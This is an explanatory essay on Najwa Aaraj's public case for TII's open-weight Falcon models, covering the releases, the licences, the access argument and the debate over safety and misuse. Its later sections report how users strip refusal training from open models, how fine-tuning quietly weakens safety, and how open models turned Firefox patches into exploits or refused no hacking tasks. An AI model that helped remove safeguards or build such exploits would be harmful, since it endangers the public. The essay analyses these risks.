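# Najwa Aaraj's public case for open AI models and the Falcon releases

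## Who Najwa Aaraj is and what TII releases

Najwa Aaraj is a cryptographer and the chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. TII develops Falcon, a family of large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them. Most leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to these closed models. TII lets anyone download the weights of most Falcon models, which makes those models "open-weight". Aaraj publicly defends this practice, arguing that it widens access to AI, speeds its adoption and advances work on safety.

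### From cryptography to TII

Aaraj's background is in security research rather than machine learning. She earned her first degree in computer and communication engineering at the American University of Beirut, then went to Princeton intending to design chips. According to Inc. Arabia's magazine profile *Rooted In Resolve* (2025), she changed course after a team led by Princeton professor Edward Felten showed how to hack an electronic voting machine. Her doctorate was in applied cryptography and embedded systems security. Her official biography, TII's *Dr. Najwa Aaraj*, lists research posts at IBM, Intel and NEC Laboratories, consulting work at Booz & Company, and then a senior vice-presidency at DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates.

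Aaraj was one of the first employees of DarkMatter. Its founder, Faisal Al Bannai, is now secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which TII is part of. Aaraj followed him there and ran TII's cryptography and autonomous robotics centres as chief researcher until May 2024, when she became the institute's chief executive. She also heads QuantumGate, an ATRC company that sells encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. She was not in charge of Falcon in any of her earlier jobs. It belongs to TII's AI centre, where Hakim Hacid is chief researcher.

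ATRC is an arm of the Abu Dhabi government, as Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) explains, and TII is a research centre within it. A sister body, ASPIRE, brings the needs of industry to TII, and another, VentureOne, turns TII's results into businesses. So Falcon is a state-backed project, even though the licences name a limited liability company as its owner. State backing probably helps explain why TII can give away models without an obvious plan to earn the money back. The state wants something other than licence fees in return. Aaraj told Inc. Arabia that one of TII's main mandates is "to build sovereign technologies in the UAE", meaning technology that the country controls itself.

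### Whose decision it was to open Falcon

Aaraj attributes the decision to Al Bannai. The host of AWS's *Global Tech Leadership* (2025), a podcast from Amazon's cloud business, asked how she had encouraged the development of Falcon. She answered that "the credit goes to His Excellency Faisal", both for pushing the team into language models and for the strategy of opening them. She introduced her list of reasons for openness by saying "I'm just here passing the message of our leader".

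Some of this may be courtesy towards a superior and former employer, but the dates support her account, since the commitment to openness was in place before it became her job to explain it. ATRC opened the first large model, Falcon 40B, in May 2023, a year before she took over as TII's chief executive. Ray O. Johnson still held that post in early 2024, when ATRC launched the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit meant to support open development around the models. In the launch announcement, carried by CXO Insight Middle East, Johnson promised "new standards for openness" and Al Bannai spoke of "greater transparency and accessibility".

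It is safer to read Aaraj's arguments as the institute's policy, which she has adopted and carries on, than as a personal conviction that produced the policy. That doesn't make them insincere. A few sentences after the remark about "our leader" she switches to "we believe", and she has presided over Falcon releases for more than two years.

### The Falcon models

Capacity ME's *Inside Falcon* dates the first announcement of Falcon to March 2023. TII publicly released Falcon 40B on 25 May. The model has 40 billion parameters, and TII trained it on one trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The smaller Falcon-7B was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, according to Microsoft's *tiiuae-falcon-7b*, a catalogue page for the model. In September 2023 TII released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

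TII has not released a model that large since. Falcon 2, released in May 2024, has 11 billion parameters, and Falcon Mamba, released that August, has 7 billion. The Falcon 3 series of December 2024 ranges from 1 to 10 billion. Aletihad's *UAE unveils most advanced Arabic-language model* (2025) reported that Al Bannai announced Falcon Arabic and Falcon-H1, whose largest version has 34 billion parameters, at an industrial fair in May 2025. On 5 January 2026, TII added Falcon H1R 7B, a model for step-by-step reasoning. On the same day, MEA Tech Watch's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026) carried the announcement of a new Arabic model.

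The newest releases date from October 2026. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency, describes three of them. Falcon-Emirati, with 7 billion parameters, handles the Emirati dialect. Falcon-ASR, with 1.6 billion, turns speech into text in Arabic and four European languages, and Falcon OCR Arabic reads text in images and documents. The report gives Falcon-Emirati a score of 84.83% on Alyah, a test of Emirati dialect and culture that TII itself published. Every open model in the comparison scored lower.

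### What a release contains

A Falcon release is a folder of files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The folder for TII's *Falcon3-7B-Base* is typical. Four weight files take up nearly all the space, and the first is 4.94 gigabytes. A 659-byte configuration file describes the network's structure. A user's own software reads that file, builds an empty network to match and loads the weights into it. It can then generate text without further contact with TII. The user can also continue the training on new data, which is called fine-tuning. The folder also contains a "model card", which is a page of documentation, and a label naming the licence.

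Those files are enough to run the model and change it. They are not enough to rebuild it, or to check what it learned from, because that would take the training data and the code that TII used. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project that checks models part by part, has an entry for the largest Falcon-H1. Here is what OSAI Index's *Falcon* recorded as of September 2025:

| Part of the release | What it is good for | Finding for Falcon-H1-34B |
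|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running and fine-tuning the model | Available, for both the base model and the version that follows instructions |
| Training data | Checking what the model learned from | A small sample of the base data; a written description of the instruction data |
| Training code | Repeating or altering the training | None found |
| Documentation | Understanding how TII built the model | Technical report, hardware details and a thorough model card; no peer-reviewed paper and no datasheet for the data |
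| Licence | Legal permission to use all this | "not an open license" |

The weights are open, the documentation is mostly open, the data is only partly open, and the training code is closed. The entry's line on base data deserves some caution because the Index quotes a Hugging Face blog post about RefinedWeb, the collection of web text used to train the first Falcon models. We probably can't learn much from that post about the data used to train Falcon-H1 two years later.

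TII's own legal texts make the same distinction, separating the "Source" form of a work, which includes software code and training datasets, from the "Object" form, which includes a trained model. Every TII licence from 2023 and 2024 states that the initial release is in "Object form only". The first of these licences required non-commercial users who passed on a modified Falcon to publish the source of their modifications, but exempted Falcon itself from this requirement.

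### The licences

The Abu Dhabi government announced in May 2023 that Falcon 40B was "open source for research and commercial use" (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *Technology Innovation Institute Launches Open Source Falcon 40B AI Model*). However, that month's licence restricted commercial use. Research use was free, but TII (2023) required anyone planning commercial use to apply for permission in writing. If TII agreed, the user owed a royalty on revenue attributable to Falcon above $1 million a year, at 10% unless TII set another rate. At 10%, a company that earned $3 million in a year from a Falcon product would have owed $200,000. TII warned in the licence's introduction that it was "different to other 'open source' licenses".

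TII replaced these terms within days. On 31 May 2023 it announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) that it was moving the model to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a work for any purpose without paying. Falcon-7B carries the same licence. Apache 2.0 was the most permissive licence in Falcon's history, and TII adopted it a year before Aaraj took charge.

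Falcon 180B brought back some restrictions. Its licence, which TII (2024) publishes with the later ones, charges no royalty but requires separate permission for "hosting use". This means offering the model to outside customers as a shared service that they call from their own programs. A firm could build a finished product on Falcon 180B without asking, but a cloud company needed permission to rent out the model itself. The Department of Government Enablement, an Abu Dhabi government body, nevertheless called the model open-source and "based on the Apache 2.0 license". The licence text does borrow from Apache 2.0, but "with a series of modifications" that include the hosting restriction.

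The licences for Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba dropped the hosting clause. In December 2024 TII replaced these one-model texts with a general TII Falcon License that it can attach to any model, and it has used this for Falcon 3, Falcon-H1 and Falcon H1R. Like the Falcon 180B licence and those that followed it, the general licence is royalty-free and binds users to a separate list of forbidden uses. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) has four items:

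- breaking any applicable law;
- exploiting or harming minors or other living beings;
- spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others;
- defaming, disparaging or harassing others.

Anyone who distributes a modified Falcon must pass these limits on. TII may change the list later, and users have to keep up with the current version. This seems to conflict with the licence's grant of "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights, and it is unclear how a court would reconcile the two. The word "disparage" is also very broad and, read literally, could cover a harsh restaurant review.

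Press accounts add to the confusion by giving Falcon H1R's licence different names. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls it the "Falcon LLM license", which is close to the name of the 2023 licence with the 10% royalty. That royalty doesn't apply to H1R, because the 2023 licence covers six named models from that year and expressly excludes all others. Aletihad called H1R an "open-source model" released under the TII licence.

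The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it, with access to the weights, the code and enough information about the data to build something equivalent. Falcon 180B, Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba, Falcon 3, Falcon-H1 and Falcon H1R are open-weight models but not open source, because their licences forbid some uses. Falcon-7B and Falcon 40B come closest because their Apache 2.0 licence permits any use, but TII released them without the full training data and code, so they most likely fall short as well.

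Calling the first Falcon models open source is defensible, because the 2024 definition came more than a year after Falcon 40B, and in 2023 many people used the term for any model with Apache-licensed weights. The term is much harder to defend for the later models, because the Initiative's older definition of open-source software already ruled out limits on the purpose of use. When Aaraj calls Falcon "open source", the phrase means that people can download the weights and use them without a fee. Several of the benefits she claims, such as training a model on private data on one's own premises, require only that.

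Some Falcon models did not meet even this looser standard at launch. Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* noted in May 2025 that Falcon Arabic was not available for download. Al Bayan mentions access to Falcon-Emirati through TII's Falcon Chat service and names no licence. Someone who has downloaded Falcon-H1 can keep running it whatever TII does next, whereas the terms of TII's Falcon mobile app grant a revocable permission that TII can suspend without notice.

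### Where Aaraj makes her case

Her statements on openness are few, and most of them come from promotional settings:

- **December 2024.** The press release for Falcon 3, which CXO Insight Middle East ran. Aaraj praises the model's efficiency and "scientific excellence"; the mention of the open-source community is Hacid's.
- **Early 2025.** The AWS podcast, with a transcript of her reasons in her own words. The host is an Amazon executive and the tone is admiring.
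- **May 2025.** A press release from Amazon on bringing Falcon to AWS customers, which makes the podcast's host a business partner. Aaraj speaks of making AI "more accessible".
- **September 2025.** The Inc. Arabia cover profile, a friendly piece mostly about her career, which TII republished.
- **October 2026.** The launch statement for Falcon-Emirati. Her subject there is sovereignty and dialect.

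Two more articles mix her words with a journalist's. Fast Company Middle East reports her views on Falcon and national sovereignty in a piece that TII republished. Computer Weekly, a British trade publication, draws on her comments to describe Falcon as the UAE's alternative to imported models and closed systems.

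## The argument that open models widen access

Aaraj makes her fullest statement on access in about two minutes of the AWS podcast. She starts with "bridging the gap with closed source models" and letting "the mass" use language models for real work. She says openness also speeds adoption, and names healthcare, law, education, energy and transport. Users can train an open model on their own data to suit local needs, and if they host it themselves, the data stays private.

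### What each claim amounts to

The "gap" could be the difference in quality between open and closed models, which open models narrow by being nearly as good. It could also be between people who can get a capable model and people who can't, in which case even a weaker model helps if it is free. Aaraj probably meant the second, because she goes straight on to talk about access. But she also reminds the host that the first Falcon led Hugging Face's leaderboard, which is a point about quality.

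Aaraj offers no figures for her forecast about adoption. A McKinsey survey from April 2025 lends it some support, with 60% of organisations saying open-source AI cost less to implement than proprietary tools. Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, which cites the survey, also reports that many companies are wary of using open models in hospitals and banks. Healthcare, the first field on Aaraj's list, may therefore be one of the slower fields to adopt them.

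The claims about local adaptation and privacy follow more directly from releasing the weights. A hospital that has downloaded a model can train it further on the hospital's own records without sending any text outside the building. Aaraj says this will "ensure" privacy, which is too strong. Local hosting keeps the data from the model's supplier, but it doesn't stop an intruder or a careless employee, and a model trained on private records can sometimes reproduce them. Aaraj is a security specialist and presumably knows this. Later in the same answer, she lists methods for private training among TII's research priorities.

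In Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*, from February 2026, Aaraj says compact models are "expanding access to advanced AI without sacrificing quality". She also says that models trained mainly on English often miss nuance and context in Arabic. This affects access too, since a free model is of limited use to someone whose dialect it handles poorly.

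None of this is about poor countries in particular, though the articles that quote her can give that impression. The Computer Weekly journalist, not Aaraj, calls Falcon "particularly relevant for emerging markets". In Rest of World, the reporter and Hakim Hacid make the case for developing nations, and Aaraj doesn't appear. Counterpoint Research's summary of a 2025 interview with her describes wide adoption in Latin America and Africa, among other regions, but doesn't quote her on it or name a user.

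Aaraj doesn't seem to have made a direct argument about developing economies. She came closest in a remark that Aletihad published in May 2025, when she said Falcon-H1 is useful "especially in settings where resources are limited but ambitions are high". That could describe a start-up in Dubai as well as a rural clinic.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

To generate text at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in memory. Developers usually store each weight in 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes (GB). Rounding each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, cuts the memory needed to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. The download times below are for the 2-byte version over a connection of 10 megabits a second.

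| Parameters | Weights at 2 bytes | Weights at 4 bits | Download time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 3 hours |
| 34 billion | 68 GB | 17 GB | 15 hours |
| 180 billion | 360 GB | 90 GB | 80 hours |

A 7B model stored at 4 bits per parameter fits on an ordinary laptop. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 34B model nearly fills the memory of an 80 GB data-centre chip, and Falcon 180B would need at least five such chips just to load.

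Running the model takes further memory. A transformer, the standard design for language models, stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Falcon Mamba instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, and TII advertises that it needs no additional memory however long the text gets. Falcon-H1 combines the two mechanisms, so its memory use still grows, but more slowly than a transformer's.

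Aaraj's argument therefore depends largely on small models. If TII released only models the size of Falcon 180B, "the mass" would in practice mean companies and universities with their own servers. Hacid told Capacity ME that TII designed Falcon 3 for consumer devices because not everyone has access to high-end graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run these models.

TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) reports scores of about 62% for the 3B model, 71.7% for the 7B and 75% for the 34B on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a collection of Arabic tests. The 7B model scored only about three points below the 34B, and it did slightly better on a set of dialect tests. These results are decent support for the claim "without sacrificing quality", at least for Arabic.

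However, TII recommends the 34B model for "high-stakes" work such as legal analysis and medical summarisation. It also warns users not to rely on any of the three models as the sole authority for medical or legal decisions. A clinic that followed this advice would need a doctor to check the output and 68 GB of memory, or 17 GB if it accepted rounded weights. It would also have to pay for electricity and install, secure and update the system itself.

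### Who uses Falcon

The Wilson Center's *The Rise of AI in the Global South* has some of the best early figures. One of the 2023 Falcon models had 128,647 downloads in July 2024, and a larger second-generation model had 26,271. The Center also counted 95 papers from 2023 and 2024 on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, that used Falcon for subjects ranging from medical triage to chemistry. The papers are better evidence than the downloads, because writing one required working with the model. But all these figures are now more than two years old.

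The latest total seems to be TII's own count of more than 55 million downloads for all Falcon models, published in May 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in August 2026 that Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Google's models had 418 million in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million. These figures cover different periods and may be counted differently, but Falcon's total over two years is only about 2% of what Alibaba reports for half a year.

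Download counts are a poor measure of access. An automated system that fetches a model every time it restarts can add thousands of downloads, while a hospital that downloads a model once for its whole staff adds one. The counts also don't show users' income or what they did with the model, and they can miss people who use it through a cloud service.

Malin (2025) reported in *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* that a filter for indecent images had 50.8 million downloads in 28 days. DeepSeek, then one of the most talked-about models in the world, had 3.7 million. Falcons AI, an Emirati company unrelated to TII, made the filter. Its name resembles that of TII's Falcon models, so readers could easily credit its downloads to TII by mistake.

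Named deployments in poorer countries would be more convincing, but they are hard to find. AgriLLM, a model for advising farmers, is the one that comes up repeatedly. In many remote areas a single agricultural adviser serves 5,000 to 10,000 farmers. Khuloud Odeh of CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, told Ciric (2025), in *From lab to field*, that her team was fine-tuning Falcon on its own data to advise farmers. She praised the range of sizes for giving the team "both lightweight and larger options". Aaraj describes almost exactly this kind of use. A month later Aletihad listed AgriLLM among Falcon's real-world applications, and CGIAR still described it as a Falcon project in its programme for COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025.

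AgriLLM, which came out that December, was built on other models. Mehdi Ghissassi is chief product and technology officer of ai71, the Abu Dhabi company that developed AgriLLM. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Grow a More Resilient Food Future*, an opinion piece posted by Hadeer Elhadary, he describes one version based on Meta's Llama and another based on Qwen.

### Stronger open models from elsewhere

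Aaraj's case for Falcon is weaker if people who want an open model now choose someone else's. AgriLLM is an awkward example for her because the organizations behind it had as much reason as anyone to prefer Falcon. The UAE's Presidential Court led the project, and ai71 is TII's partner in the deal that brought Falcon to Amazon's cloud customers.

Ghissassi's explanation is language coverage. The Llama version covers eight major languages and the Qwen version more than 100. Falcon-H1's coverage is less clear, since Aletihad reported more than 100 languages and Counterpoint Research lists 18. Aletihad credits the larger number to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A tokenizer may be able to split text in a language the model hasn't learned, so 18 is probably the more useful figure.

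Quality doesn't seem to have ruled Falcon out. The model card from ai71 gives scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a fine-tuned Falcon 3 on 800 farming questions, with and without retrieval (letting the model consult documents before it answers).

| Model | Correctness, alone | Correctness, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed, not fine-tuned) | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-10B, fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.55 |
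| Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Falcon narrowly came last of the three open models, but it is also the smallest. At 2 bytes per parameter, it needs about 20 GB, compared with 60 GB for Qwen and 140 GB for Llama. It might well have been the better choice for a farmers' organisation with one modest machine.

All three open models beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which supports Aaraj's point about what people can do with local data. The result warrants caution because ai71 ran the test itself with GPT-4o as the judge, and GPT-4o with retrieval covered more of the facts in the reference answers than Falcon did (0.63 against 0.46).

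Falcon is much further behind on general ability. TII reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Falcon H1R 7B a score of 16 on version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. When that version appeared in January 2026, the leading closed model scored 51, and the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-4.7, came fairly close with 42.

Opper's *Falcon-H1R-7B*, a page that relays the firm's data, ranks the model 351st of 524. The model scored 80% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 2% on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer's command line. Aaraj said at its launch, in a statement carried by Aletihad, that it "achieves near-perfect scores on elite benchmarks", which isn't true of most of these tests. But most of the models ranked above it are far too large for a laptop, and TII's results put it level with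 or ahead of 8B models on several tests.

Falcon's best claim to widening access is in Arabic. Computer Weekly reported in February 2026 that Falcon-H1 Arabic led the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, and in TII's own tests the 34B version beat a Llama model twice its size. But TII has also built its own leaderboard, and the Hugging Face page introducing it, *QIMMA قِمّة*, faults both versions of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard for not checking the quality of their test questions. If TII is right, Falcon's lead there is somewhat weaker evidence of its ability in Arabic.

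Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (2026) provides an outside check that includes legal questions in Arabic. Its multilingual open models include recent ones such as Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek v4, but the Falcon models in that group are the older Falcon 3 series from 2024.

Falcon also has competitors in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026 another institute there, IFM, released six models called K2 Horizon with their training data and code, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code* (2026). The following month, *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported the launch of Jais 3, an Arabic model from a university and a company in Abu Dhabi.

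Aaraj could reply that her argument is about open models in general, and that a farmer who gets good advice from Qwen still benefits from openness. This seems right, and AgriLLM is good evidence for it. But Falcon then has a smaller role, as a strong option in Arabic and on small machines, and as a fallback if Meta or Alibaba stops releasing weights. Peter Pugh-Jones of the software company Confluent warned in Rest of World that with open source "support can shift quickly when something newer or better emerges". TII benefits from this freedom to switch when users leave closed models, but it can also lose Falcon users the same way.

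### Computing power, skills and data

The other objection is that free weights remove only one of the obstacles. Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a February 2026 panel that named five barriers to wider access, none of which was a lack of models: energy, computing power, data, talent and frameworks for responsible use. The Wilson Center credits open models such as Falcon with bridging "the model gap", but expects poorer countries to keep struggling to get chips and skilled people.

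AgriLLM suggests that getting data is a much bigger obstacle than paying for computing. Fine-tuning the Qwen version took eight high-end GPUs about 38 hours, which would cost around $900 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Many universities in poor countries could afford that. For the data, more than 15 partners, including the World Bank and the Gates Foundation, contributed material, and agronomists wrote or approved many of the question-and-answer pairs. Few ministries or start-ups could assemble such a group.

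Language data is even scarcer, and people who have no text in their language gain little from the right to fine-tune a model. The panel heard that less than 2% of the world's datasets represent sub-Saharan Africa. Nature Asia describes a study of 64 African languages in which models did far worse in nearly all of them than in English, with especially large gaps for open models.

TII has two partial answers. One is to rent out the computing. Under the agreement that Amazon (2025) announced, developers can call Falcon over the internet and pay by use, so they don't need to buy GPUs. But these customers send their data to Amazon's servers, so they give up the privacy of hosting the model on their own premises. Users with little equipment therefore get less of this privacy, at least until the private-computation methods that Aaraj wants to develop are practical for everyday use.

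The other answer is the Falcon Foundation. Verdict (2024) reported at the foundation's launch that TII had pledged it $300 million. Aaraj says its main aim is to increase adoption of Falcon and support individuals and businesses with specific uses. That much money could pay for a lot of computing time and training, but neither account names a project that the foundation has funded.

### Access for everyone and sovereignty for the UAE

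Aaraj also defends Falcon as a national asset. Fast Company Middle East's *How TII is driving strategic sovereignty through AI and advanced technologies* reports that she links Falcon's success to the principle "Made in UAE for the UAE". In the same article, she describes TII's goal as technological sovereignty, especially where export controls, cost or limited access stand in the way. On the podcast, she says TII works on technologies relevant to "the UAE sovereignty" while establishing itself as "a global tech leader".

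These aims are more compatible than they might seem. The UAE can still use the weights after giving them away, and every foreign user adds to the country's standing. Other governments also worry about depending on a supplier who might raise prices or cut off access, and downloaded weights help reduce that dependence.

In the June 2026 United Nations University article *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us*, Tshilidzi Marwala distinguishes countries that adopt systems developed abroad from countries with the skills and institutions to build their own. He thinks open models can help a country move from using AI to building it, but only alongside investment in education, research and infrastructure. The UAE's TII has the staff and money to make the next Falcon, while a ministry in another country can adapt the current one but has no say in what TII builds next.

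TII's choice of what to build next reflects Emirati priorities. In October 2026, according to Al Bayan, Aaraj said that sovereign AI requires models that understand language as people use it in daily life, and she gave the Emirati dialect as an example. Building models for that dialect is a sensible use of Abu Dhabi's money, but it does little for speakers of Hausa or Quechua.

The UAE's independence has limits too. Amazon's announcement describes the Falcon models as "trained on AWS infrastructure", so TII has relied on an American company for at least some of the computing behind its sovereign model. AgriLLM shows that a country can have a good deal of control without making the original model. ai71 took weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, fine-tuned them in a UAE data centre and published the result. Alibaba can't take that model back, and TII offers much the same assurance to anyone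 who downloads Falcon.

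## The argument that openness aids safety, and the problem of misuse

TII can't withdraw a Falcon model once people have downloaded it. This protects a hospital or ministry that has built something on the model, but it also means that a faulty or dangerous model can remain in use. Aaraj believes openness makes AI safer overall. On the AWS podcast, she said that opening models brings more outside work on their privacy, trust and transparency, so safety work "advances much quicker". She told Fast Company Middle East that Falcon "reinforces AI safety, ethics, and bias reduction research".

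Aaraj gave no example in either interview of a fault that outsiders had found in Falcon, or of a repair that followed. The Computer Weekly journalist supplies some of the reasoning, writing that community testing makes the models more robust. Aaraj herself says in the article that open release supports transparency "while encouraging responsible adoption".

### How outside testing could improve a model

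Her reasoning seems to be that when TII publishes the weights, outside researchers can run the model, look for faults such as biased answers or leaks of personal data, and publish what they find. TII would then correct the faults in the next Falcon, and other developers would learn from them too.

The early part of this argument is sound. A researcher who can use a model only through its developer's service can send it questions and read the answers, but one who has the weights can also study the network's internal workings, alter them, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, without asking permission. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accepts in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that some safety research, including some of its own, requires the weights. That paper is mostly a warning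 about open models, so the concession counts for more than the same statement from TII would.

Cryptographers already work this way, which may be why the argument comes naturally to Aaraj, although she doesn't draw the comparison in either interview. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes candidate methods for digital signatures so that cryptographers can try to break them. Aaraj told Fast Company Middle East that TII had contributed to six of the 14 candidates then advancing. But NIST's candidates face years of attack before anyone has to rely on them, whereas people can start using a Falcon model as soon as outside researchers can test it. The user of a published signature method also keeps a secret key, but open weights have no equivalent, because whoever downloads them has the whole model.

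The argument that openness aids safety is weaker when someone has to explain a fault. A researcher could show that Falcon-H1 gives worse advice about one group of patients than another, but would probably need the training data to trace the cause. TII has published only a small sample of that data, so the researcher would have to leave the explanation to TII.

The safety argument also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. The Wilson Center's count of 95 papers shows that outside researchers use Falcon, but someone who uses it for medical triage isn't necessarily looking for its flaws. Researchers who want their findings to matter have a good reason to test the models that most people use, and Alibaba's Qwen now has far more downloads than Falcon.

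The last step, repair, works differently for a model than for ordinary software, because TII can fix a fault only by publishing new weights, and nobody has to switch to them. This is tolerable for bias or privacy, since a hospital using the model suffers from the fault and wants the better version. But someone using the model to write malware doesn't want the fix and will keep the old copy. Finding and fixing faults in public should therefore help much more with bias and privacy than with misuse.

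Publishing a fix can even help an attacker. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Aaraj's case for access also relies on users fine-tuning the model on local data, which can make it less safe. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, often in ways that standard tests did not detect. A hospital that adapts Falcon to its own records could therefore unknowingly end up with a less safe model than the one outside researchers examined.

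### What Aaraj has said about misuse

The most direct lead is a session that Aaraj and Hakim Hacid were scheduled to hold at AI for Good, a summit organised by the United Nations' telecommunications agency. According to the programme text, AI for Good's *Open Source AI*, Falcon's creators would discuss "how they are mitigating the risks" while making the most of generative AI. The text is undated, but it lists Aaraj as chief executive, so the session probably took place in May 2024 or later. The text mentions only one specific concern, "protecting our data", and describes no measures. Because it was written before the session, it can't establish what either speaker said there.

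Her other remarks on safety are general, and few people in the industry would disagree with them. Before TII's first open-source AI summit in Abu Dhabi, she said in a TII statement that the event would foster innovation "with equity and safety at its core", and spoke of "responsible and ethical deployment". The AWS host didn't ask about misuse of Falcon and Aaraj didn't bring it up, but the conversation was a friendly one about leadership, so her silence is weak evidence of what she thinks about misuse.

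She is much more specific about AI agents, models that can act through other software as well as produce text. "With models, it's one thing," she told Fast Company Middle East, but agents make decisions independently and have access to their users' data, machines and networks. She called for checks on an agent's identity and permissions, assessments of software vulnerabilities, and controls on "privilege escalation", in which a program gains rights that nobody meant to give it. Without these, she said, "we're going to face serious challenges with agentic AI." She explained her emphasis: "I'm not an AI expert, I'm a security expert."

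This is sensible advice. An agent that pays a company's invoices needs to read the invoices but not the staff's medical records, and the company could require a person to approve large payments. Such controls belong to the systems around the model, so they matter just as much for an agent built on a closed model as for one built on Falcon, and Aaraj draws no distinction between the two. They protect an organisation from its own agent, but they do not restrain a criminal who runs an agent at home and gives it every permission, which is the case that worries critics of open weights.

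Her other security theme is privacy. In Amazon's May 2025 announcement she called privacy-preserving machine learning a "key part of this mission". On the podcast she had listed private training, private inference (running a model without exposing the user's data) and private federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. If private inference worked well, it could make misuse harder to catch even on closed models, because the company couldn't read its customers' requests to notice that one of them was preparing an attack.

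### Safeguards that users can remove

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use, ban customers and withdraw the model. AISI notes that once the weights are public, a developer can't apply monitoring, filters or bans to every copy. Refusal training stays in the model, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed.

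Falcon's small size makes misuse even harder to monitor. Capacity ME reports that some laptops can run Falcon 3 offline, which helps a clinic with a bad connection but also means that nobody else can see what the user is doing. TII's acceptable use policy forbids illegal and harmful uses, but TII can't detect a breach on a private machine. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta as a warning, because its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though its licence expressly prohibited military use.

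Some developers release open models with few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, it refused some hacking tasks, but its refusals did little to hinder the testers. These results don't show how often Falcon refuses.

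Defenders of open models answer that closed ones aren't secure either. Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School made this point at a Georgetown University event covered by Broadband Breakfast's *Risks of Open Source AI Also Exist in Closed Systems* (2025), saying that researchers had got around closed models' guardrails "quite easily". He is right that these guardrails can be bypassed, but a company that finds a flaw in its own service can fix it for every customer at once, and TII can't do that for a Falcon model on someone's laptop.

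### How much risk Falcon adds

TII could make a better defence by arguing that Falcon's marginal risk is low, meaning that it enables little harm that people couldn't already cause with other models and tools. A criminal who wants an unmonitored model will presumably choose the most capable one available, and Falcon H1R is far behind the best open models in general ability.

OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. As Petropoulos and colleagues recount, the company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions, concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models, and published the weights.

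Whether this reasoning works depends on how good the alternatives are. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in general ability between open and closed models. AISI measured the gap in hacking ability, as did the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

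| Measured by | Ability | How far open models trailed closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best open model, 177 for the best American one |

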